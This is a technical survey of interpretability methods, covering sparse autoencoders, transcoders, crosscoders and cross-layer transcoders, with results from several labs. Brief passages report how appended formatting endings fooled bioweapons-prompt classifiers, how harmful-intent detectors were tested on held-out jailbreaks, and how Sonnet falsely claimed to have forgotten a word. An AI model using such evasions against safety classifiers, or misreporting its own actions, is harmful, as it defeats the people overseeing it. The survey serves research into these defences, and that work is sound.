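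In the February experiments, this "tanh" penalty improved the trade-off between sparsity and accuracy, often by a wide margin. But the features were much harder to interpret, and some fired on more than 10% of tokens. The team couldn't fix this and dropped the idea. When Anthropic tried the penalty again in August, the problem was gone. The team guessed that the April changes were responsible but didn't test which one.

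The August experiments compared six kinds of autoencoder on a medium-sized model, using about 260,000 features. Claude 3 Haiku judged how interpretable the features were. In one test, it saw the strongest examples for two features and had to decide which would fire on a new text. The newer kinds all beat the standard autoencoder but scored about the same as one another, so the team concluded that ease of use might matter more in choosing among them. The team had picked these tests partly because their scores improved as the training loss fell, so the tests were not an independent check on whether the loss was the right target.

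The recipe that Anthropic published in January 2025 combined the tanh penalty with JumpReLU, an activation function that Google DeepMind had introduced for autoencoders in *JumpReLU SAEs + Early Access to Gemma 2 SAEs* (2024). An ordinary ReLU with a bias of −0.1 screens out weak inputs but also lowers strong ones, turning 1 into 0.9. A JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.1 sets inputs below the threshold to zero and leaves those above it unchanged. The autoencoder learns a separate threshold for each feature. The jump gives no useful gradient for learning these thresholds, so training uses an approximate gradient near them.

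To reduce dead features, the January recipe also brought back a very small penalty on features that don't fire, which the team found extremely helpful. The recipe set the starting biases so that about 10,000 features fire on each input, regardless of dictionary size. The team had not extensively tested the individual decisions.

None of these changes removed the incentive to fuse separate concepts. In the earlier example of the blue square, the L1 penalty was about 30% lower for one combined feature than for two separate ones. The tanh penalty is 50% lower, because each active feature adds about the same amount. The new recipe reconstructed activations better from a few features, but that doesn't mean the features were better units.

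### What the dictionaries lacked

Even the largest dictionary lacked features for many concepts that Sonnet clearly had. Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them. To check a concept, they ran a prompt that mentioned it, took the five most active features on the last token, and had Claude explain each one. A person then judged whether any explanation was specific to the concept.

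Whether a concept had a feature depended largely on how often it appeared in text. The team checked chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 examples in each category. A concept had a 50% chance of having its own feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live features. For the largest dictionary, that was a little less than once in 12 million tokens. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with around a billion live features.

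In July 2024, Chris Olah estimated that Sonnet probably had at least a hundred times as many features as the team had found. The dictionary had features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but the model also knew about small coffee shops and street intersections, and he reasoned that each neighbourhood must contain at least a hundred such things. The team also expected the amount of training data to grow in proportion to the number of features. Because computation scales with features multiplied by training steps, a hundred times as many features would take about ten thousand times as much computation. Templeton and colleagues accepted that finding every feature in every layer with current methods would take far more computation than training the model.

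The dictionary may still represent a concept that lacks its own feature by combining other features. It could represent New York City, for example, with one feature for large cities that aren't capitals and another for New York State. Missing features are therefore less serious for reconstruction, but they are still a problem for anyone searching the list of features for a particular concept.

A larger dictionary would not necessarily be more correct. Leask and colleagues found two kinds of feature in the larger dictionaries of smaller models, those that only duplicate information and those that add it, and both seem to have counterparts in Sonnet. The single San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary became two and then eleven in the larger ones, while a group of earthquake features in the larger dictionaries had no counterpart in the smallest. The missing concepts were a reason to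 build bigger dictionaries, but Leask and colleagues' result implies that size alone would not settle what the parts of the model are.

Researchers also lacked a good test of whether features are real. In an April 2024 experiment, Anthropic removed or doubled individual features in a four-layer model and compared the damage with that from other changes of similar size. The features mattered significantly more than chance would predict, which was encouraging. But Shi and colleagues report a 2026 finding that autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting point score close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. A good score on such an evaluation is therefore weak evidence that training has found the model's own units.

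### Detection and discovery

By early 2025, researchers had begun to ask whether SAEs were useful for anything that simpler methods could not do. SAEs are usually compared with linear probes, which are classifiers trained directly on a model's activations using labelled examples. A linear probe learns one weight for each entry of the activation vector and takes very little compute.

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a negative result on detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. To measure how well detectors generalise, they tested them on kinds of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) that were absent from the training data. Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A detector that used a single SAE feature could not fit the training data. A detector with about 20 features fitted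 the training data and worked on similar prompts, but did distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

They also trained probes on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations. These did worse than probes on the original activations, which suggests that the reconstruction lost some of the relevant information. The team decided to make fundamental SAE research a lower priority for the time being.

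A broader study reached a similar conclusion. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared SAE probes with simple baselines on more than a hundred classification datasets, including under conditions where they expected features to help, such as scarce data and wrong labels. On average, the SAE probes did worse than the baselines in each of these conditions. The researchers added in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to practical usefulness. This matters for Anthropic's recipe because the 2024 revisions had mostly aimed at a better trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity.

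Anthropic's own evidence had been more mixed. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise prompts about bioweapons. Classifiers trained on features did about as well as those trained on raw activations, or slightly better, on synthetic prompts, and slightly worse on prompts written by people. Features had their clearest advantage on prompts translated into other languages and encodings such as base64, where they scored 0.96, compared with 0.90 for raw activations, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The team got this result with an autoencoder trained on data that was 90% biology.

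The main defence of SAEs is that they should be used to discover concepts, not to detect known ones. To train a probe, researchers must name a concept in advance and collect labelled examples of it. The probe then has an advantage in detection because it can learn from everything in the activations, while an SAE's features lose some of that information. An SAE needs no labels and can reveal concepts researchers had not thought to look for.

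Templeton and colleagues asked Sonnet to forget a word. The model cannot do that, but it replied that it had. Among the features active just before the reply, the team noticed one for internal conflicts and dilemmas, which they might not have thought of in advance. When they clamped it to twice its maximum, the model revealed the word and explained that it could not forget. They also built probes for a few concepts from the same handful of examples they had used to find the features. They could not interpret any of the probes, and most failed to steer the model as intended.

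The bioweapons classifiers provide a more systematic example. One of the features that the feature classifier relied on most was for instructions about academic formatting, which counted as evidence that a prompt was harmless. Bricken and colleagues wrote three endings that activated this feature and added each to 300 harmful prompts. Almost all of the resulting 900 prompts fooled both the feature classifier and the one trained on raw activations. Endings chosen by inspecting the raw activations were far less effective.

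The case for using SAEs for discovery is plausible but less well tested than the case against using them for detection. It rests mostly on individual examples, and Kantamneni and colleagues found that simple methods without SAEs could identify spurious correlations like this one about as well. They left open whether SAEs are useful for other tasks. Anthropic has kept using SAEs, and in a June 2026 update it called them "a valuable tool" and introduced a version that averages over whole turns of a conversation.

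## 2024: transcoders and crosscoders

The SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet show which concepts are present in the activations at one point in the model. Tracing a circuit also requires knowing the computations that turn those activations into later ones, and many of these computations happen in MLP layers. During 2024, researchers inside and outside Anthropic developed two new kinds of dictionary. Transcoders learn features of what an MLP layer computes, and crosscoders learn features that several layers share.

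### Why two dictionaries do not make a circuit

Suppose a researcher trains one SAE on the residual stream just before an MLP layer and another on the layer's output. Drawing a circuit requires knowing how strongly each earlier feature affects each later one, but these effects change with the input because they pass through the layer's nonlinear neurons.

A layer with a single neuron is enough to show this. Before the layer, a feature for semicolons points along (1, 0), and a feature for text inside an academic citation points along (0, 1). The neuron adds their strengths, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU:

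n = ReLU(semicolon + citation − 1)

After the layer, an SAE feature for semicolons in citations is active at strength n.

| Text | Semicolon | Citation | Before the ReLU | Later feature | Later feature with "semicolon" removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prose | 0.8 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| A citation | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

Removing the semicolon feature switches off the later feature in a citation but has no effect on it in ordinary prose. The gradient from the semicolon feature to the later one is likewise 1 in the citation and 0 in prose. If one semicolon in ten appears in a citation, the average effect is 0.08, which doesn't match the effect in any actual text.

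A real layer is harder to analyse because one SAE feature's direction usually spreads over many neurons, each with its own threshold. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a researcher who finds that, on one input, a feature for Polish surnames activates some later feature. The researcher still doesn't know whether English surnames would activate the later feature too, or whether Polish surnames sometimes fail to.

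### One fixed weight per connection

A transcoder is a sparse network that learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. For an input vector x, it computes:

- feature activations: f = ReLU(W_e x + b_e)
- predicted output: ŷ = W_d f + b_d

Training a transcoder minimises ‖MLP(x) − ŷ‖² + λ‖f‖₁, which is the SAE loss with the target changed from x to the layer's output, MLP(x). Researchers can then replace the MLP layer with the transcoder.

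In the example, the transcoder needs one feature, with encoder direction (1, 1) and a bias of −1. The weight from the semicolon feature to this feature is the dot product of the semicolon feature's direction and the encoder direction, (1, 0) · (1, 1) = 1, and is the same for every text. The semicolon feature therefore contributes 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 in both rows of the table. In prose, this is below the threshold of 1, so the transcoder feature is inactive. In the citation, the citation feature adds another 1, so the transcoder feature is active at 0.8 + 1 − 1 = 0.8. The ReLU now acts inside a feature, after all the contributions have been added, and the connections between features are linear.

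For a layer with only one neuron, the transcoder feature is a copy of that neuron, whose incoming weights were already fixed. A transcoder is useful for a real layer with thousands of polysemantic neurons, where a researcher can learn little from the fixed weights into the neurons. Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* that a transcoder and an MLP layer have almost the same structure. But the sparsity penalty makes the transcoder's hidden units interpretable.

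The calculation also works across several layers. Because the residual stream is a sum, its dot product with a later feature's encoder direction splits into one term for each earlier feature:

contribution of feature i to feature j = fᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

Here fᵢ is the earlier feature's activation, dᵢ its decoder direction and eⱼ the later feature's encoder direction. The dot product depends only on the transcoders' weights, so only the activation changes with the text. For paths through attention, Dunefsky and colleagues treat the attention pattern as fixed, so the head's effect is also linear and its OV matrix enters the product.

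The same method works for input tokens. Multiplying a feature's encoder direction by every token's embedding shows which tokens would directly activate it. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, the top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so the researchers could tell without looking at any text that it responds to surnames, mostly Polish ones.

Shi and colleagues describe two limits of this formula. First, it applies only when the later feature is already active, so it measures how much one feature contributes to another but not whether that contribution is enough to activate it. Second, the weight is a property of the transcoder, so it describes the original model only as far as the transcoder imitates the MLP layer well, and the formula does not account for the imitation error in the contributions.

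### Where the idea came from

In January 2024, Anthropic reported experiments with sparse networks, very similar to transcoders, that predict an MLP layer's output from the residual stream before it. It noted that the networks' weights would make circuit analysis much easier. The features were interpretable, but the team could not yet say whether they were better or worse than SAE features. A 2023 code repository by Li, Marks and Mueller had offered a similar tool under the name "MLP stretchers".

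Dunefsky and colleagues credited both sources with proposing the idea but said neither had explored it in detail. They also thanked Joshua Batson of Anthropic for the discussion that led them to study transcoders. Anthropic therefore shares credit for the basic idea, but the published method came largely from researchers elsewhere. Dunefsky at Yale, Chlenski at Columbia and Ge's group at Fudan University worked out how to evaluate transcoders and find circuits with them. Ameisen and colleagues later wrote that the core logic of Anthropic's attribution graphs is essentially that of Dunefsky and colleagues, extended to features that write to several layers.

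### Are transcoder features as good as SAE features?

A fixed weight between features would be of little use if the features couldn't be interpreted. To compare interpretability, Dunefsky and colleagues took 50 random features from a transcoder and 50 from an SAE, both trained at layer 15 of Pythia-410M, an open language model. They shuffled the features and judged each one from the examples that activated it most strongly, without knowing whether it came from the transcoder or the SAE.

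| Judgement | Transcoder | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable | 41 | 38 |
| Possibly interpretable | 8 | 8 |
| Not interpretable | 1 | 4 |

With 50 features from each, the difference between the SAE's 38 interpretable features and the transcoder's 41 is too small to mean much. But 16 of the SAE's interpretable features seemed to fire on a single token regardless of context, compared with 6 of the transcoder's.

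They also compared how well the two methods preserve the model's predictions at a given L0. They replaced an MLP layer with the transcoder, or its output with an SAE's reconstruction, and measured how much worse the model predicted the next token. On GPT-2 Small and two Pythia models, the transcoders did as well as the SAEs or better, and the gap seemed to widen with model size. But the researchers had tuned the learning rate on transcoders, which may have put the SAEs at a disadvantage.

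Google DeepMind got the opposite result with Gemma Scope, its public collection of dictionaries for the Gemma 2 models. According to Shi and colleagues, transcoders did strictly worse than SAEs on MLP outputs at all six layers tested in the 2-billion-parameter model. DeepMind listed its own tuning among the possible explanations. Each group may have found an advantage for the method it tuned more carefully, so these comparisons don't show that transcoders describe a layer more accurately than SAEs. The main argument for transcoders is the circuits they make possible.

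### Circuits found with transcoders

To find a circuit, Dunefsky and colleagues start from one active feature, calculate the contributions of all earlier features and attention heads, keep the largest, and repeat this for each of those. They tested the method in what they call blind case studies, trying to work out a feature's meaning without reading any of the text that activates it. In one study, of a feature in layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, earlier features for semicolons contributed most on the token where the feature was strongly active. Through attention heads, the feature also received contributions from a year one token earlier, a surname before that, and an opening bracket a few tokens further back. The researchers guessed that the feature fires on semicolons in bracketed citations. When they then looked at the examples that activated it most strongly, these included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn,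 1984)".

This is a better test than explaining a feature after reading its examples, because a faulty method would have produced a wrong guess. The test isn't completely blind, since first-layer features often stand for single tokens and reveal much of the text. For most of the studies, the researchers therefore also did not let themselves check which first-layer features were active.

Given "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", GPT-2 Small tends to continue with a two-digit number greater than 37. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had traced this behaviour in 2023 and found that the MLP at layer 10 was important. Dunefsky and colleagues revisited the circuit by running the model on all 100 prompts of this form, with start years from 1700 to 1799, and examining the layer's transcoder features whose activations varied most. The top features each fire for years in a certain range and raise the scores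 of the years that follow. They connect most strongly, through one attention head in layer 9, to first-layer features for two-digit numbers. These connections are visible from the weights alone, although only 100 of the vocabulary's more than 50,000 tokens are two-digit numbers.

The researchers then compared transcoder features with neurons as units for describing this layer. They ranked both by how much their activations varied over the 100 prompts, kept the top few, set the rest to zero, and measured how much more probability the model gave to correct years than to wrong ones. With up to 23 units, features did better than neurons. Adding the 24th feature, which raised the scores of all years about equally, made performance drop sharply. Even the complete transcoder did not match the original layer. But the features gave a much shorter description, because a handful of them recovered most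 of the behaviour and it took many more neurons to do the same.

Ge and colleagues also used transcoders on GPT-2 Small, together with SAEs on the embeddings and attention outputs. With the attention patterns held fixed, every connection in their graph is linear, so the contributions from the starting points of all the paths add up exactly to the activation being explained. These starting points include the SAEs' reconstruction errors, which nobody can interpret, and the researchers leave them out when they isolate a circuit. They can measure how much the remaining circuit explains without rerunning the model with parts removed.

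One of their circuits tracks whether the text is inside square brackets. A feature for the opening bracket switches on an "in-bracket" feature at later tokens, and a feature for the closing bracket switches it off. At one token after a nested pair had closed, the opening brackets contributed 314% of the in-bracket feature's final strength, because the closing bracket had cancelled much of it. Someone looking only at activations would see a moderately active feature and miss the two large opposing effects.

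Both groups worked mainly with GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model, and a few hand-picked behaviours. Their results show that transcoders can produce circuits that a person can read and check. Dunefsky and colleagues acknowledged that more systematic tests would strengthen their case.

### The five hurdles of July 2024

In Anthropic's July 2024 update, Chris Olah listed the obstacles that still stood between the team and a mechanistic understanding of neural networks:

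- **Missing features:** dictionaries recover only a small fraction of a model's features.
- **Cross-layer superposition:** several layers can represent one feature together.
- **Attention superposition:** several attention heads can share one function.
- **Interference weights:** overlapping features have weights between them that serve no purpose.
- **Zooming out:** millions of small facts do not add up to an understanding of the whole model.

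Olah thought researchers could work on these hurdles in parallel, whereas ordinary superposition had blocked much of the research that depended on resolving it. Transcoders were meant to address an obstacle not on the list, the nonlinear function between one dictionary and the next. The team published the crosscoder in October to deal with cross-layer superposition.

Neither tool was designed to deal with interference weights, a problem that affects the fixed weights that make transcoders attractive. In the first section's triangle of concepts, Korean text points along (1, 0) and HTTP requests along (−0.5, 0.87). Suppose a later feature passes on "Korean text" and reads along (1, 0). Its weight from Korean text is 1, as it should be. The feature has nothing to do with HTTP requests, but its weight from them is −0.5, only because the two directions overlap.

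On a single text, most features are inactive, so many interference weights have no effect. Someone who reads the weights directly, to learn what the model does on all texts, cannot filter them out this way. Shi and colleagues describe a 2025 analysis by Olah and others, published in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, of one feature in the one-layer model from *Towards Monosemanticity*. The intended weights and the interference were of similar size, so no cutoff could separate them. The analysis suggested that studying a model across all inputs might depend on whether researchers can ignore the interference. The weights a transcoder gives are the same for every input, but some may be meaningless.

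Attention also remained a problem. A later update in the Transformer Circuits Thread reported significant evidence that attention heads share functions in real language models.

### Features spread over layers

Superposition can occur across layers because each layer adds its output to the same residual stream. Two neighbouring layers can therefore act almost as parallel branches, although the later one can also read what the earlier one wrote. If a model has more layers than a computation has steps, it can split one step between two layers. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) describe this as natural for a deep model in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*.

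Anthropic had already found a related case in January 2024, in a small model whose training encouraged sparse activations. One neuron responded to "'s" after "it", to a slash after "and", and to "of" after "many" or "some". No other neuron distinguished these cases, yet the model made sensible predictions for each because the rest of the residual stream carried the missing information. A dictionary trained on that layer's neuron activations could not have separated the three cases.

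A second difficulty in deep models is that a feature often persists in the residual stream for many layers after one of them writes it, so SAEs at every layer learn it repeatedly. Lindsey and colleagues give an example in which two features are present in the same five layers and combine to form a third, which is present in the last three. Separate SAEs would list 5 + 5 + 3 = 13 features, and many of the arrows connecting them would show only that a feature is still present. Ideally, there would be three features and two arrows.

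### How a crosscoder works

A crosscoder has one list of features for several layers. For two layers with activation vectors x₁ and x₂, the basic version computes:

- feature activations: f = ReLU(E₁x₁ + E₂x₂ + b)
- reconstructions: x̂₁ = D₁f + c₁ and x̂₂ = D₂f + c₂

Each feature has a single activation but a separate decoder direction for each layer. Its direction can therefore change from layer to layer, and what makes it the same feature is that it is active on the same tokens. The loss is

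‖x₁ − x̂₁‖² + ‖x₂ − x̂₂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ (‖d₁ᵢ‖ + ‖d₂ᵢ‖)

where d₁ᵢ and d₂ᵢ are the decoder directions of feature i in the two layers. Suppose a concept is present in both layers at length 1. Two SAEs would represent it with one feature each, for a total penalty of 2λ. A crosscoder can use one feature, and its penalty is also 2λ, because the two lengths are added. The sum therefore makes crosscoder and SAE losses comparable, and a feature that spans layers gets no discount.

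Lindsey and colleagues could also have treated the two directions as one long vector of length √2. The penalty would then be about 1.41λ and favour shared features. They note that this version makes better use of a limited number of active features across the whole model, but they used the sum in all their experiments.

Their crosscoders come in three variants, which differ in where features read and write.

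| Variant | Each feature reads from | Each feature writes to |
|---|---|---|
| Acausal | all layers | all layers |
| Weakly causal | one layer | that layer and all later ones |
| Strictly causal | the residual stream at one layer | the outputs of that layer's MLP and all later MLPs |

The acausal crosscoder is the most flexible variant, but it is awkward to use for circuit analysis because information from a late layer can determine whether a feature is active in an early layer. The weakly causal variant removes this problem, though its features still reconstruct the activations they read, as an SAE's do. Strictly causal features predict only what the model computes afterwards, as a transcoder's do.

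### Crosscoders against separate SAEs

Lindsey and colleagues trained an acausal crosscoder on the residual stream at every layer of an 18-layer model and compared it with 18 separate SAEs. With the same total number of features, the crosscoder had a much lower loss. Many of the SAEs' features represented the same thing in different layers, which left fewer for everything else.

With the same amount of computation, the SAEs did better than the crosscoder. Each crosscoder feature needs weights for all 18 layers, so training a crosscoder takes as much computation as training 18 SAEs that each have as many features as the whole crosscoder. At large scales, the crosscoder needed about twice as much computation as the SAEs to reach the same loss. Computation limited the size of Anthropic's dictionaries, so the crosscoder also helped less with missing features than its efficient use of features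 suggests.

The crosscoder's advantage was largest when the researchers counted the features active anywhere in the model. This count favours crosscoders by design, since a concept that lasts for 18 layers counts once for the crosscoder and up to 18 times for the SAEs, but it is the relevant count for someone reading a circuit. The researchers noted that one could try to group matching SAE features after training, but randomness in SAE training would make this difficult.

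The weakly causal crosscoder needed slightly more computation than the SAEs and slightly less than the acausal crosscoder, but it used its features three to four times less efficiently than the acausal one. The team also tried limiting each feature to a window of neighbouring layers, hoping for a compromise that needed little computation. The loss changed steadily as the window grew from one layer to all 18, and no width stood out as best.

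### Do crosscoders find cross-layer features?

The lower loss shows that layers share a lot of structure, but not that they compute features together. Lindsey and colleagues also measured the length of each feature's decoder vector at every layer. For most features, the length peaked at one layer and fell off before and after it, often so gradually that the feature was present in most of the model. Cross-layer superposition would produce this pattern, but the same pattern would appear if one layer produced a feature and later layers amplified it. The researchers said circuit analysis would be needed to tell these explanations apart.

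Each feature's directions were much more similar from layer to layer than chance would predict, but they changed substantially even where the feature was strong. The residual stream preserves a direction unless a layer changes it, so some layers must be rewriting these features. The team also trained a crosscoder on the activations before an MLP layer together with that layer's output. Many features appeared in both, often in quite different directions, which suggests that MLP layers change the direction of many features without changing their meaning. Treating the two versions as one feature simplifies the circuit graph but leaves out work that the layer does.

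Later evidence is less favourable to standard crosscoders. *fmxcoders*, a 2026 paper that proposes a modified design, reports that the decoder lengths are misleading because they spread evenly over the layers, even though on average only one or two layers effectively determine whether a feature is active. Features that depend on a single layer tend to capture surface patterns such as digits, while those that draw coherently on several layers correspond to recognisable concepts such as US states. If this holds generally, the 2024 crosscoders removed duplicates but found few features that layers build together.

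Lindsey and colleagues also used crosscoders to compare models. They trained one with a million features on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model it was fine-tuned from. Between four and five thousand features belonged to each model alone, and the rest were shared. The team found most of the exclusive features hard to interpret. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues later found that exclusive features tend to be more polysemantic and to fire more often than shared ones.

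### Further from the model itself

Crosscoders also allow much shorter circuits. Suppose a feature reads at layer 1 and writes to every later layer, and a feature at layer 10 depends on it. With SAEs, a researcher would have to trace the same concept through each layer in between. With a weakly or strictly causal crosscoder, the researcher can connect layer 10 directly to layer 1. Lindsey and colleagues warned that this causal account probably differs from what happens in the model. If layers 2 to 9 maintain or rewrite the concept, the graph omits them, and damaging layer 5 could have effects the graph would not predict.

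The team described the move from neurons to SAE or transcoder features, and then to crosscoders, as a gradual departure from the literal model. Researchers can add the remaining errors back as extra features so that the simplified version's activations exactly match the original's, but its mechanisms may still differ. Transcoders already involved a similar trade-off within one layer, since they replace thousands of neurons with a sparser network that behaves in much the same way. The team thought the gain in interpretability would probably justify the distance from the original. The same October note reported early experiments with the strictly causal variant, called a "cross-layer transcoder", which predicts MLP outputs as a transcoder does but works across several layers like a crosscoder.

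## March 2025: the cross-layer transcoder as a replacement model

The early experiments with a "cross-layer transcoder" that Lindsey and colleagues mentioned in October 2024 grew into Anthropic's next major paper, *Circuit Tracing*, published on 27 March 2025. Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) on an 18-layer research model, which they call 18L, and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic had released to customers in late 2024. They then replaced the models' MLP neurons with CLT features and used the result to study how a model arrives at its answer.

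### What a CLT computes

A CLT has one set of features for each MLP layer of the model it imitates. For 18L that makes 17 sets, because the model's first layer has no MLP. A feature belongs to the layer where it reads the residual stream, and it writes to the output of that layer's MLP and of every later one. For layer ℓ, the CLT computes:

- feature activations: a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ)
- predicted MLP output: ŷ_ℓ = Σ D_k→ℓ a_k, summed over every layer k up to and including ℓ

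x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, E_ℓ is the encoder matrix, and D_k→ℓ is the decoder matrix through which layer k's features write to layer ℓ. JumpReLU is the learned-threshold function from the revised autoencoder recipe. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026), which presents a library for training CLTs outside Anthropic, gives the same two equations with a constant offset added to each.

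Suppose a model has two MLP layers and a two-dimensional residual stream. On one token, a Copenhagen feature at layer 1 is active at strength 2. Its decoder directions are (1, 0) for layer 1 and (0.5, 0) for layer 2. A Denmark feature at layer 2 is active at strength 1, with decoder direction (0, 1).

| MLP layer | From Copenhagen | From Denmark | Predicted output | True output | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
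| 1 | (2, 0) | – | (2, 0) | (2, 0.1) | 0.01 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (1.1, 1) | 0.01 |

With a separate transcoder for each layer, the layer-2 transcoder would need its own Copenhagen feature to produce the (1, 0).

Training minimises

Σ_ℓ ‖y_ℓ − ŷ_ℓ‖² + λ Σ_i tanh(c ‖d_i‖ a_i)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, summed over the layers. The second is the sparsity penalty, summed over all features. The vector d_i is all of feature i's decoder directions joined end to end, and λ and c are constants the researchers choose. The layers have to be trained together because the error at layer 2, for example, also depends on the features of layer 1.

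In the example, the total error is 0.02. Copenhagen's joined vector is (1, 0, 0.5, 0), which has length 1.12. If c is 4, as in the training recipe that Anthropic published in January 2025, both tanh terms are almost exactly 1 and the penalty is about 2λ. Two per-layer transcoders (PLTs) would use three features for the same reconstruction, with a penalty of about 3λ.

### What the design inherits

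Hardly any single part of this was new.

| Part of the CLT | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| A long list of features with few active at once, trained on squared error plus a sparsity penalty | The sparse autoencoder of 2023 |
| JumpReLU and the tanh penalty | The revised autoencoder recipe of January 2025 |
| Reading before the MLP and predicting what comes out of it | The transcoder |
| One activation per feature, with a separate decoder for each layer | The crosscoder |

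Without the decoders that write to layers later than the one where their feature reads, a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) is a stack of ordinary transcoders like the ones Dunefsky and colleagues used. When attention and normalisation are held fixed, the connections between CLT features are linear for the same reason as the connections between features in those transcoders.

The sparsity penalty in the 2024 crosscoder experiments added up the lengths of a feature's decoder vectors. The CLT's penalty instead uses the length of the single vector formed by joining them. According to the crosscoder note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, this version might be preferable when researchers don't need to find layer-specific features or compare losses with those of separate autoencoders.

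Combined with tanh, the change greatly reduces the penalty for sharing a feature across layers. Suppose something contributes to each of four layers at strength 0.1. With c at 4, four separate features would incur a total penalty of 1.52λ (0.38λ each), while one shared feature, with a joined strength of 0.2, would incur 0.66λ. At higher strengths, extra layers add almost no penalty. A feature that contributes 0.5 to a single layer incurs 0.96λ, and writing at the same strength to three more layers adds less than 0.04λ.

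A CLT will therefore tend to use one feature for several layers whenever that reconstructs the outputs about as well as separate features would, whether or not the layers compute something together. I think this matters for every result that counts CLT features, because a low count comes partly from the model and partly from the training objective.

Ameisen and colleagues found that JumpReLU with tanh gave a modestly better trade-off between error and L0 than the alternatives they tried, but suspected that other choices would do about as well. In the January recipe, λ starts at zero and rises steadily over the whole run. The researchers also shuffled their training data token by token, and reported significantly worse results without this.

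### Why many layers write the same thing

One reason to expect repeated writing in a real model is that the residual stream's vector gets longer from layer to layer. In 18L this growth is exponential, and Heimersheim and Turner had earlier observed the same in GPT-2 and two other families of models. Each layer reads the stream only after normalisation, which divides it by a measure of its size, so anything written early shrinks in relative terms. If a layer writes a direction at length 1 when the stream has length 10, the direction accounts for a tenth of the stream's length, but only a hundredth once the stream reaches length 100.

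Heimersheim and Turner conjectured that this growth is useful because it lets a model drown out old information without erasing it. Later layers must then keep amplifying whatever the model still needs. PLTs, like neurons, represent each round of amplification separately, whereas a CLT can represent them all with one early feature.

Ameisen and colleagues describe amplification as the most extreme case of cross-layer superposition. This stretches the idea somewhat, because amplification is a chain of steps in which a layer first reads what an earlier layer wrote. Lindsey and colleagues had treated amplification and cross-layer superposition as rival explanations for features that persist through the model, and had warned that using a single feature leaves out what the layers in between do.

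### The replacement model

The trained CLT can stand in for the model's MLP layers. The replacement model runs like the original, with two changes at every layer:

1. When the computation reaches the input of an MLP, the CLT computes the activations of that layer's features.
2. At the output of the MLP, the sum of what this layer's features and all earlier ones write there overwrites the original output.

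The attention layers run as usual and compute their own patterns from whatever is in the stream.

Errors build up in the replacement model. The CLT learned from the original model's activations, but here it reads a stream that its own earlier predictions have already altered. JumpReLU can turn a small deviation into a large one. For example, if a feature has a threshold of 0.1 and earlier errors lower its input from 0.11 to 0.09, the feature switches off and contributes nothing to any of the layers it writes to. The attention patterns also shift, because the model computes them from the same altered stream.

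Ameisen and colleagues tested how often the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's. With the largest CLT on 18L, the tokens matched on about 50% of the test prompts. The match rate rose with CLT size and was higher for CLTs than for PLTs with the same total number of features.

The researchers drew prompts at random from an open collection of text. To leave out "boring" tokens, they kept only prompts where 18L predicted the next token correctly with less than 80% confidence. The replacement model predicts the correct token on about half of these prompts.

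The match rate on ordinary text is hard to estimate. Excluding confident predictions probably lowers the reported figure, because a somewhat inaccurate model can still guess an obvious next word. Excluding the tokens that 18L gets wrong could raise or lower it. The replacement model also keeps the original attention layers, so the features deserve only part of the credit for the matches.

The replacement model gets half of these tokens right with every MLP replaced at once, a much harder test than those for earlier dictionaries, which usually replaced one layer at a time. But it fails on the other half, so it can't substitute for the original model. To trace circuits, the team used a local replacement model, which adds the errors for one prompt back in so that the outputs match exactly.

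### Size and quality

The team trained CLTs of several sizes on each model. The figures for the largest were:

| | 18L | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features, all layers together | 10 million | 30 million |
| Training tokens | about 3 billion | about 16 billion |
| Training data | pretraining text | pretraining and fine-tuning data |
| Normalised reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |
| L0 | 88 | 235 |

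The smallest CLTs had 300,000 features. As the CLTs got larger, error fell on both 18L and Haiku, while L0 stayed roughly constant on 18L and fell on Haiku.

L0 here counts the active features per token across the whole model. In 18L, 88 active features per token spread over 17 layers average about five per layer. The autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet had up to 300 active features per token at a single point in the model, although they were trained on a larger model and on a different target. Even at this sparsity, a 20-token prompt produces about 1,760 feature activations in 18L and 4,700 in Haiku.

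The researchers aimed for L0 values in the low hundreds because early trials suggested that these gave readable results in their interface. For Haiku, they also had to raise the sparsity penalty as the CLT grew to keep L0 from rising with it. The number of active features therefore reflects how much a person can read more than how many things the model is doing at once.

On Haiku, the CLT left nearly twice as much of the MLP output unexplained as on 18L, even though it used more than twice as many active features per token. The Haiku result is less encouraging because Haiku is much closer to the models that safety researchers need to understand.

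### Compared with per-layer transcoders and neurons

Ameisen and colleagues compared CLTs on 18L with per-layer transcoders (PLTs) and with the model's own neurons, setting neuron activations below a threshold to zero. They tried a range of thresholds. They had found that neurons are easier to interpret at higher activations, so raising the threshold makes the remaining activity easier to interpret but removes more of what the layer computes.

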